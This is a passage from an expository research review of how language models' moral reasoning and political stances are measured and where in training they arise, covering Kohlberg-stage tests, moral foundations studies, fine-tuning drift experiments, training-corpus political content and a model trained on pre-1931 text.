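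The researchers then compared each justification with the action the model chose. The two were fairly strongly associated (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). But some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was most common in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least common in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained for reasoning.

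The researchers' explanation, moral ventriloquism, is that raters reward answers about rights and dignity, so post-training teaches models to talk this way whether or not they reason this way. They have three arguments for it, none of them conclusive. The first is the contrast with people, but this could arise because people find it hard to compose a justification on the spot, whereas models write fluently. Models may even be better at writing principled arguments than at picking out principled considerations. In 2023, GPT-4 gave 56% of its ranking points to postconventional considerations, while 86% of these newer models' texts were postconventional. The comparison is rough because the models and dilemmas differ, but it fits the idea that models learn the vocabulary more easily than the judgment.

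The second argument is that a system can't be reasoning about harm, property or loyalty if it responds to questions about all three at the same stage. This seems too strong. A stage is a broad type of argument, so someone who had reached stage 5 could be expected to argue at stage 5 about both theft and promises. People vary more from one dilemma to another than the models do, but the models' uniformity is compatible with applying the same principles everywhere.

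In Kohlberg's theory, people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts, so a choice doesn't have a stage of its own. A stage 5 argument for an action that the researchers link to stage 4 counts as a mismatch between justification and choice, but the argument may be coherent. Instead of comparing stages, it would be better to check whether the argument supports the choice, and better still to change the argument and see whether the choice changes.

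The researchers also concede that their test may be circular, because the definitions of the highest stages resemble the answers that raters reward. As a partial control, they offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less training on moral answers, which they say has lower stage scores. But its published average is 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than those of six other models. All 13 models had also been through post-training, so the study can't show that the language came from post-training rather than pretraining.

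Another of their analyses suggests that the judge may respond to style. Measures such as the density and grammatical complexity of a model's prose explained 68% of the variation in average stage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $k$ unrelated predictors explain on average a share $k/(n-1)$ of the variation among $n$ respondents by chance. With 13 models and four predictors, that share is a third.

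### Moral foundations and moral mimicry

Moral foundations tests seem to separate models better. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models from six companies and a representative American sample rated the wrongness of 116 short scenarios from 0 to 4. The scenarios included a student copying a classmate's answers (fairness) and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty).

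On average, the models were harsher than Americans on violations of care, fairness and liberty (which the theory's supporters added later), and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and purity. A general tendency to rate high or low can't explain this, because it would shift the ratings for all the foundations in the same direction. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and most companies' larger and newer models were further from the human average. The gap between models and humans was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

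Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, found no such liberal profile when they asked four models how much they agreed with statements about the five original foundations. The models' default answers matched those of neither American liberals nor conservatives. The models agreed more than people did with statements about all five foundations, including authority and purity. The use of different models may explain some of the contrast with Kirgis's results, but the format probably does too, because a tendency to agree raises every score on this questionnaire.

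Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also had the models answer as liberal and conservative characters, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa. The conservative characters scored about 1.4 points higher on authority and purity than real conservatives did on a six-point scale, a gap of more than two standard deviations. The models got the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives right but greatly exaggerated its size.

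Models can also change their moral reasons to fit a political identity while defending the same verdict. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models a scenario, a liberal or conservative identity, and a verdict to justify. He counted the words associated with each moral foundation in their answers. Moral foundations theory predicts more words about care and fairness in the liberal versions, and more about the other three foundations in the conservative ones. Of 60 comparisons across four models, 49 went in the predicted direction, and the differences in the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

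The prompt had already fixed the verdict, so the models' reasons can't have produced it. They were rationalizations, and their content depended on the political identity in the prompt. The experiment used old models and doesn't show that models always work this way, but a researcher who inferred a model's moral reasoning from the words in its explanations could be measuring ideology a second time. Emler made the same criticism of the DIT's use in people.

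### Does changing a model's values change its politics?

A correlation between moral values and politics can't show which affects the other, so Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tried to change models' values. They gave the Political Compass Test to 12 models, from small Llama models to GPT-5.2. Each prompt began with answers to a moral questionnaire, presented as the model's own, that either endorsed or rejected one value. The values were the five moral foundations, utilitarianism (the view that people should do whatever brings the greatest overall benefit) and deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences).

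For each model, the shift is the difference between its two positions,

$$\vec{\Delta} = (e_{\text{endorse}} - e_{\text{reject}},\; s_{\text{endorse}} - s_{\text{reject}}),$$

where $e$ is the economic score and $s$ is the social score, both from −10 to +10. A positive shift is towards the economic right or towards social authoritarianism. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other instructions. In one, the questionnaire answers belonged to another person, and the model had to predict that person's politics. In the other, the model was a political strategist choosing the response most likely to attract a voter with those moral views.

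| Value | Economic shift, as itself | Social shift, as itself | Distance moved, as itself | Distance, predicting a person | Distance, attracting a voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
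| Utilitarianism | +2.4 | +2.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Deontology | −1.5 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The shifts and distances are averages over the 12 models, and the distances combine both axes. Care and fairness moved the models left and towards libertarianism, while loyalty, authority and purity moved them mainly towards authoritarianism, as moral foundations theory predicts. The two prompts differed only in the moral answers, so that difference caused the shifts. But the models were responding to an instruction, which they could follow without working out any political conclusion from a moral premise.

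Some instructions nearly determine the answer. A model that has to endorse statements about obeying authority has already largely placed itself on a scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Just telling the models that they strongly endorsed authority moved them 9.1 points on the social axis, compared with 6.8 when they had to endorse the statements.

The models may also be imitating people, having learned that those who value purity tend to be conservative and answered as they would. The last two columns favour this explanation. For six of the seven values, the models moved further when predicting someone else's politics than when answering as themselves, and for all seven they moved furthest as strategists. The models can make these predictions by knowing which politics usually go with a value, without holding the value themselves. The same knowledge could produce the shifts in their first-person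 answers, with their usual opinions limiting the size of those shifts.

Yuan and colleagues also recruited 100 people and compared those who leaned towards utilitarian answers with those who didn't. The utilitarians were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian, the same directions as in the models. They see this as a sign of a stable link between moral and political views. But a model imitating people would show the same link, so we can't use the human data to tell imitation from reasoning.

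Utilitarianism overlaps less with the political questions than authority does, which makes its effect more interesting. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. The models largely agreed on the direction of the shift when the prompt contained answers to utilitarian dilemmas (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), but much less when it only stated that they strongly endorsed utilitarianism (0.22).

A better test would use questions on which a value implies one answer and its usual supporters give another. A model told to value purity might support strict limits on industrial pollution if it reasoned from the value, but oppose them if it imitated American conservatives. Researchers could also invent a moral principle that no known group holds. The existing experiment shows that a model's political answers can depend on a moral premise in the prompt, but not how much its answers without such a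 prompt depend on moral premises it learned in training.

### Running the human regression on models

The full decomposition would use a regression such as

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I_i + \beta_2 M_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is respondent $i$'s score on a set of moral opinions, $I_i$ is its ideology, $M_i$ is its moral reasoning and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever they leave unexplained. As with the church data, leaving out one predictor shows how much variance it alone explains. For moral reasoning, this is $R^2_{I,M} - R^2_{I}$.

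If each model is one respondent, the regression describes the opinions that models give as themselves. Researchers can ask a model every question many times and average its answers, which removes much of the noise. Finding enough models is difficult, and none of the studies described above tested more than 21.

Having the model answer as different personas would supply thousands of respondents, but the regression would then describe how the model portrays people. If the model exaggerates how much conservatives care about authority, ideology will look like a stronger predictor than it is. Even answers that reproduced the church results exactly might not reflect the model's own opinions.

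Researchers could also treat separate conversations with one model as respondents. To match the model's P score with its opinions, they would have to give it every measure in the same conversation, where its earlier answers could influence later ones. Even if they varied the order, they would learn only why the model's answers differ between conversations. If it supports assisted dying in 95% of them, researchers could learn something from the regression about the other 5%, but little about why support is so common. Individual models are therefore the best respondents, even though there are few of them.

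The measures also need changes. The churchgoers rated their own politics, but a model's self-rating may reflect training to appear neutral, so its answers to policy questions would be more informative. Researchers could measure ideology with questions on taxes and trade, and keep assisted dying and abortion for the outcome, so that the two don't overlap. The outcome should be the probability that the model takes each position, with some statements worded for it and some against. For moral reasoning, the P score is more suitable than the stage of the model's own arguments, which hardly varies and may depend on style.

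Religious belief has no clear counterpart in a language model. A churchgoer's answer about the virgin birth is tied to an upbringing, a congregation and often a commitment to obey certain teachings. A model may explain what Christians believe, or answer yes or no, without any of these. Researchers could measure how much weight a model gives to religious premises in moral arguments, but they would first need to show that this measure predicts anything. Leaving religion out would distort the results, because fundamentalism and the P score explain some of the same variance in people, and a regression without fundamentalism would attribute all of that shared variance to the remaining predictors.

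None of these studies fully separates a model's ideology from its moral reasoning. Tanmay, Khandelwal and Han measured moral reasoning and verdicts but had no independent measure of ideology. Kirgis measured moral foundations, and Yuan and colleagues manipulated values without measuring moral reasoning. Someone else may have published a regression that separates the two.

### Too few models, and too much alike

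Ordinary regression assumes that respondents are independent. Models are not, because developers train them on much of the same text, build new versions from old ones and sometimes train one model on another's output. A standard approximation for respondents who come in groups is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents, $m$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group. Kirgis's 21 models come from six companies, 3.5 per company on average. If the correlation within companies were 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 21 models would carry about as much information as 8 independent ones. Similarity between companies would reduce this further. Researchers should at least check whether a formula fitted to five companies' models predicts the opinions of the sixth's, much as Narvaez and colleagues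 checked their church formula on students.

A model might also score well on familiar dilemmas from memory. The story of Heinz, for example, appears in many textbooks, often with an explanation of which answers count as advanced. One check is to take the English results that Khandelwal and colleagues published and average the scores for old and new dilemmas separately. GPT-4 averaged 55.6 on the five old dilemmas and 55.8 on the four new ones. ChatGPT averaged 39.6 and 58.7, and Llama 2 averaged 38.4 and 62.0. Memory should have raised the scores on the old dilemmas, but there is no sign that it did. However, the new dilemmas may be easier, since random ranking scores five points higher on them, and they have no human scores for comparison. They have also been public since 2023, so researchers testing current models should write others.

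The most serious obstacle is that models vary so little. A predictor that hardly varies can't explain much variation in anything else, even if it has a strong effect. On the eight dilemmas that all seven of Tanmay and colleagues' models answered, every model except GPT-3 scored between 49 and 59. By comparison, ninth-graders and graduate students in Rest's sample differed by 31 points. Opinions can be just as uniform. In Barmettler's Swiss referendum study, most models sided with the same two parties.

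Statisticians call this range restriction, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose P scores and opinions have a correlation of $r$ in people. If the total variance of opinions is set to 1, the P score explains $r^2$ of it and everything else accounts for $1 - r^2$. Now suppose that a one-point rise in the P score has the same effect in models, and that the other influences vary as much as in people, but that the standard deviation of the P score is only $u$ times the human one. The variance explained by the P score falls to $r^2u^2$, and the total falls to $1 - r^2 + r^2u^2$. The correlation in models is therefore

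$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

In the church study, $r$ was 0.65. If models' scores have 30% of the human spread, then

$$r' = \frac{0.65 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.4225 + 0.4225 \times 0.09}} = \frac{0.195}{0.785} \approx 0.25.$$

The variance explained drops from 42% to 6%, although moral reasoning affects opinions exactly as strongly as before. A researcher who saw only the 6% might wrongly conclude that moral reasoning has little effect on models' opinions.

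A spread of 30% may be too high. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the models' 13 average stages have a standard deviation of about 0.26, compared with about 1.1 for the human distribution. The ratio is 0.23, which would reduce the variance explained to under 4%. This comparison is rough, because averages over dozens of responses vary less than single classifications, and because a stage is not a P score.

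Such a weak correlation is also hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.25 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 120 independent respondents, compared with about 16 for a correlation of 0.65. With 13 models and three predictors, chance alone would explain 25% of the variance on average, four times as much as moral reasoning really explains in this example.

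Personas can create the opposite problem by exaggerating differences between people. If they doubled the human spread, the same formula would give a correlation of 0.86, and moral reasoning would appear to explain about 75% of the variance. The share of variance explained therefore depends heavily on the sample. The regression weight (the change in opinion that goes with one extra point on the P score) is a better basis for comparing models with people because range restriction doesn't change it, although it does make the weight harder to estimate. The comparison still requires metric invariance.

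Adding more models would help only if they differed more from one another. Researchers can instead create differences by training copies of one open model on different material. They can then measure each copy's ideology, moral reasoning and opinions. Because they would know how the copies' training differed, they could also see which changes in the data altered which scores.

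## Which stage of training gives a model its opinions?

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers who have these checkpoints can ask the same questions of the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after preference optimization to find out when the answers change. If they also have the training data, they can estimate which side the texts in each stage take and compare that with the model's stance at the end of that stage. Commercial developers rarely release checkpoints or training data, so this research mostly uses open models with 3 to 13 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

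### Why a matching corpus is weaker evidence than retraining

If a model's stance changes between two checkpoints while the questions stay the same, the training in between caused the change. Identifying which documents were responsible requires other methods, such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of single training examples. The comparison can't explain a stance the model already had at the first checkpoint.

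Comparing a model with its corpus can help trace its opinions back to pretraining, but the evidence is weaker. If most of the documents about assisted dying in a corpus favour it, and so does the model trained on that corpus, the model may have learned its view from those documents, or it may have derived the view from a general principle it learned from other writing in the corpus, such as writing about patients' rights. To find out, researchers have to train two copies of the model on different data and keep everything else the same. Pretraining is so expensive that most experiments of this kind change only the later stages.

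### Political content in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three families of open models with their training data. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the models' pretraining corpora do not overlap. Only OLMo 3 had public data and checkpoints for the later stages of training. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the stances in each dataset and those of the model trained on it.

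| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 ranked answers | Preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |
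| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data had less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was much more one-sided. In validation tests the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true skew may be larger. The researchers also matched documents to news outlets where they could, and 80–86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is not a fully independent check, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list leaned left.

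To get from general leaning to stances, Ceron and colleagues had another language model label whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. A dataset's stance on a policy is

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{support}} - n_{\text{oppose}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{oppose}}}.$$

RefinedWeb had 839 documents in favour of expanded environmental protection and 217 against. The difference divided by the total is 0.59. On tougher law and order, it had 705 in favour and 919 against, which gives −0.13.

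The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries. Each statement had six versions, including one negated and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a score for each policy, from −1 (always opposed) to +1 (always in favour).

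The models mostly favoured the welfare state, environmental protection, international cooperation and a liberal society, and opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on migration. The datasets leaned the same way, with an average correlation of 0.88 across all seven pairs of model and dataset. The datasets and most of the models leaned least on law and order. On each policy, OLMo 3's base model leaned in the same direction as the later checkpoints, though less strongly. Ceron and colleagues conclude that models already match their data after pretraining. Pythia is the exception, since its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. It gave many invalid answers, and it leaned slightly towards restricting migration while the Pile leaned slightly against.

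These correlations rest on only eight policies. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between OLMo 3's base model and the data from the end of its pretraining runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so the rise to 0.96 after fine-tuning could easily be chance. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. A model whose score on every policy was a tenth of its corpus's score would still have a correlation of 1.

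A bigger problem is that the corpora are so alike. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, and Falcon 2's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88. Together, these figures imply that Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which is not part of its training data, is between about 0.84 and 0.91. So a model can match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The results fit the theory that models absorb opinions from pretraining text, but they also fit any other process that would give models the views common in English writing on the web. Ceron and colleagues describe the relation as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

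### Fine-tuning the same model on different data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed only the post-training data. They began with four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, and saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 training steps. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. The questions came from a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

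For a topic $T$ and a stance $s$, they define the drift between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ as

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s,$$

where $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$. They also record the drift time, the fraction of the training stage that passes before this probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a popular dataset of real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a popular dataset of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the slant of the data.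 About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The dataset must have caused the difference here, because both copies started from the same weights. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. The answers in both came from earlier OpenAI models, so the fine-tuning passed on another model's way of handling contested questions. That explains where the Llama model got its neutrality, but not how the OpenAI models got theirs.

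Preference optimization had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further on two standard sets of ranked answers, using three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes large departures from the fine-tuned model. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns directly from the ranked pairs, and SimPO is a simpler variant that stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one leads by a set margin. The table shows how much each algorithm changed the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback, one of the two sets.

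| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for DPO but too strong for SimPO. SimPO's change on immigration is larger than the 0.15 rise from Alpaca, which they count as evidence that supervised fine-tuning shifts stances strongly. A safer claim is that preference optimization on standard data usually moves stances less than supervised fine-tuning does, and that the size of the change depends on the algorithm and topic.

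They blame the data for the small effect. In the standard sets, the preferred and the rejected answer usually take much the same stance and differ in style or length. The formula that DPO minimizes for each pair makes it easy to see why this matters:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If both answers support immigration and the preferred one is clearer, the model learns to be clearer, but the comparison does little to favour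 one view of immigration over another.

To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained some copies of the models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. When the pairs favoured support, DPO now raised the smaller Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make that its most common stance. PPO changed almost nothing in either direction, but it had more effect once the researchers weakened its penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's opinions if the rankings consistently favour one side and the settings allow it. Companies that use their own rankings may get quite different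 results from those obtained with the public datasets.

### Favouring one country over another

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether models favour particular countries in conflicts between them. They used seven pairs of a base model and the chat model built from it, three from Western developers (Meta, Google and Mistral) and four from Chinese ones. They claim that the bias starts in post-training, not in pretraining. The title is a little misleading, since post-training uses data too.

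Each of their scenarios describes a dispute between two countries whose names are left blank. In one, a military plane from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, and B calls the incursion deliberate. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries in both orders. Their main analysis uses the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the model usually chose a different country for each question, as it should if it favours one of them.

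The score for each choice is its log-odds, $\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})$, calculated from the probabilities of the next token. A score of 0 is an even split, and a positive score favours China. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from 0. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western developers' models moved against China in post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04. Among the other Chinese developers' models, Baichuan's rose from −0.25 to +0.17 and Zhipu's from −1.47 to −0.10, while 01.AI's Yi fell from −0.47 to −0.72.

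Six of the seven shifts match the developer's side, but with so few developers this could be chance ($p = 0.125$). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives $p = 0.032$, partly because Qwen's shift is very large. Qwen is also the only Chinese chat model that clearly favours China. The results don't show that anyone at Alibaba intended this. Bladon and Bent point out that training for other purposes, such as helpfulness, could change a model's attitude to countries as a side effect.

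The six base models that Bladon and Bent call nearly neutral have scores from −0.15 to −0.73, all on the anti-China side, and −0.73 is about 2 to 1 against China. One of the six, Mistral's, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score is very weak evidence of a leaning. Bladon and Bent set aside Zhipu's base model, whose unusual results suggest that its pretraining may have included examples of instructions and answers.

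### Do the three studies conflict?

Ceron and colleagues trace a model's opinions to pretraining, Bhatia and colleagues to supervised fine-tuning, and Bladon and Bent to post-training in general. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bhatia and colleagues started with finished base models and did not examine pretraining. Their results rank the stages within post-training and are compatible with any amount of influence from pretraining.

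Much of the remaining disagreement comes from teams defining "stance" differently. The next table uses invented figures for a model that gives mostly neutral answers at first and learns to take sides during fine-tuning.

| Measure | Base model | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of support / neutral / oppose | 0.15 / 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | Support +0.45 |
| Support minus oppose | +0.10 | +0.40 | Same direction, stronger |
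| Log-odds of support against oppose | +1.10 | +1.10 | None |

Fine-tuning has a large effect on the measure in the first row, which Bhatia and colleagues use. On the measure in the second row, which resembles the score that Ceron and colleagues use, the base model already leans toward supporting the policy. Both descriptions are correct, because the model is three times as likely to support the policy as to oppose it both before and after fine-tuning, but takes a side much more often afterwards. This could also explain David Rozado's finding that base models look politically neutral and fine-tuned ones lean left.

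Post-training did more to Qwen 2.5 than make it more likely to commit to an answer. Bladon and Bent measured log-odds, as in the third row of the table, and these changed by about 3.

The difference in topic may account for this. English web text contains far more support for environmental protection than opposition to it, so a base model can learn a clear leaning from it. There is no obvious reason for the same text to favour Indonesia or Canada in an invented dispute over airspace. If pretraining leaves a model undecided, a fairly small amount of one-sided post-training could determine its opinion. The weak stances on law and order in both the corpora and the models fit this explanation. No one has yet tested the same checkpoints on both kinds of question. Bladon and Bent suggest using staged checkpoints such as OLMo's, which would also show which part of post-training is responsible.

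The other possible explanation is that base models, which haven't been trained to answer questions, have preferences that the questions fail to bring out. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question to prompt an answer, but if a base model still went off topic, GPT-4o would probably have classified the result as neutral. Ceron and colleagues got weak and often invalid answers from their base models, even with 12 different instructions.

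Bladon and Bent avoided this problem by reading probabilities directly, and in six of their seven base models the two answer letters together had a probability of at least 0.99. This shows that the models recognized a multiple-choice question, but not that they connected the letters with the countries. A model that didn't connect them would split its probability evenly and look neutral, whatever it had absorbed about China. Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule out that post-training only made an existing bias measurable, although they think this is less likely for Qwen. They could test this by giving the base models disputes in which one side is clearly wrong. If a base model still split its probability evenly, its even split on China would be little evidence that it was unbiased.

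Even in a chat model, counting only the final answers can miss a bias that shows up in the log-odds. When Qwen 2.5 wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China almost exactly half the time, because it tended to choose option B whichever country that was. Its log-odds still favoured China by 0.84.

### Does post-training create a view or select one?

A base model can continue an essay for assisted dying or one against it, so in a sense it already contains both views. Post-training might make one of them the default without teaching the model anything new about assisted dying. To make the distinction precise, one can treat the base model as a mixture of the kinds of writer it is able to imitate:

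$$P(s \mid q) = \sum_k w_k\, P_k(s \mid q),$$

where $P_k(s \mid q)$ is the probability that a writer of kind $k$ takes stance $s$ on question $q$, and $w_k$ is how much weight the model gives to that kind of writer. Post-training selects a view if it changes the weights $w_k$, and creates one if it changes what a given kind of writer would say.

Suppose a pretrained model imitates two groups of writers equally often. One group supports assisted dying with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, so the model supports it with probability 0.55. If post-training makes the model imitate the first group 90% of the time, perhaps because raters like that group's tone, the probability rises to 0.83, even if no post-training example mentions assisted dying. The opinion then comes from both stages, because pretraining determined which views the model associates with each group and post-training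 determined how often it imitates each one.

The evidence points to some of each. Using their artificial pairs, Bhatia and colleagues found it easier to strengthen a stance the fine-tuned model already leaned towards than to reverse it, as one would expect if training mostly selects. They attribute this to the DPO formula, which ties the model to its starting point, so another algorithm might behave differently. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen's chat model favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most (+0.88) and the English-sounding Bretherland least (−1.03). Alibaba's post-training is unlikely to have included opinions about Zhaodong. The more likely explanation is that Qwen learned in pretraining which names sound Chinese, and that a preference it acquired or strengthened in post-training carried over to the new name.

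Post-training data can also teach opinions directly. In the example answers OLMo 3 was trained to imitate, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one. The stages also overlap. Ceron and colleagues list FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, among the sources of the earlier OLMo 2's pretraining data. A base model trained on such material has already had some training as an assistant.

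Researchers could separate the two possibilities by pretraining models on corpora with different opinions and then giving them identical post-training. The models should still differ at the end if post-training mainly selects from opinions learned in pretraining, and should end up alike if it creates them. The Llama and Qwen models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat all became more neutral, which suggests that fine-tuning largely decides how often a model takes sides. But nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows how much the opinions in the models' pretraining data differ, so this is a weak test of where those opinions come from.

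### Partisan and historical corpora

In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues studied partisan pretraining text and found, according to Bladon and Bent, that its slant predicted how models behaved on contested topics. This is important early evidence that pretraining text matters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would survive the post-training that chatbots receive today. Ceron and colleagues also cite work on later stages of training, in which researchers trained models towards particular political opinions and made them slightly less left-leaning.

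A more drastic change of corpus is to train only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

The Economist gave the World Values Survey to a group of language models that included Talkie. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian newspaper's account of the test, reports that every model except Talkie fell in the self-expressive half of the survey's map of values, where people put more weight on tolerance and civil rights. Talkie's answers were more conservative and less secular, but still less traditional than those of the countries of Latin America and Africa.

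Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, concludes that changing a model's training texts can significantly change its answers. That is probably true, and Talkie's answers differ from the other models' in the direction one would expect from text written before 1931. But Talkie differs from those models in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from the opinions in its pretraining corpus.

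Talkie's post-training was also unusual. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Training on an 1859 etiquette manual could make a model more conservative, whatever its pretraining data. They then used preference optimization with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and a final round of fine-tuning on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Both of these later steps could have made Talkie's opinions more modern. Levine and colleagues say this kind of training inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after it.

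Some modern text also slipped through the filter into the old corpus, perhaps in documents with the wrong date or in later introductions to old books. Talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks would make the model more modern, so the gap might be wider with a clean corpus.

Talkie is also a much weaker model than ChatGPT or Claude. Its training text came from scanned pages with many transcription errors. In the developers' experiments, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or about 70% after automatic cleaning. A weak model is more likely to misunderstand a survey question and answer almost at random. As on the Political Compass Test, random answers would probably move Talkie towards the middle of the map, making it look more traditional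 than the other models.

A better comparison would use the "modern twin" that the developers also trained, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages. They offer it for controlled comparisons in their model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Researchers could give both base models the same post-training and then the same survey, with reverse-worded questions to detect random answers. Any difference between the twins would come from the pretraining corpora. It could reflect the text's genre and quality as well as its age, since one twin was trained on scanned books and court decisions and the other on websites. A third model, trained on recent books, newspapers and court decisions, would help separate the effects of period and genre.

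## Can an opinion be traced to particular training documents?

Comparing whole corpora could show that old text makes a model more conservative, but not which books or newspapers had that effect. Tracing methods, also known as training data attribution, estimate the effect of single documents, such as how the model's stance on assisted dying would change if one document had been missing from the training data or had counted for more or less.

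The direct way to test whether a document influenced a model's opinion is to retrain the model without that document. This requires a separate training run for each document, which is impractical for a corpus of millions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

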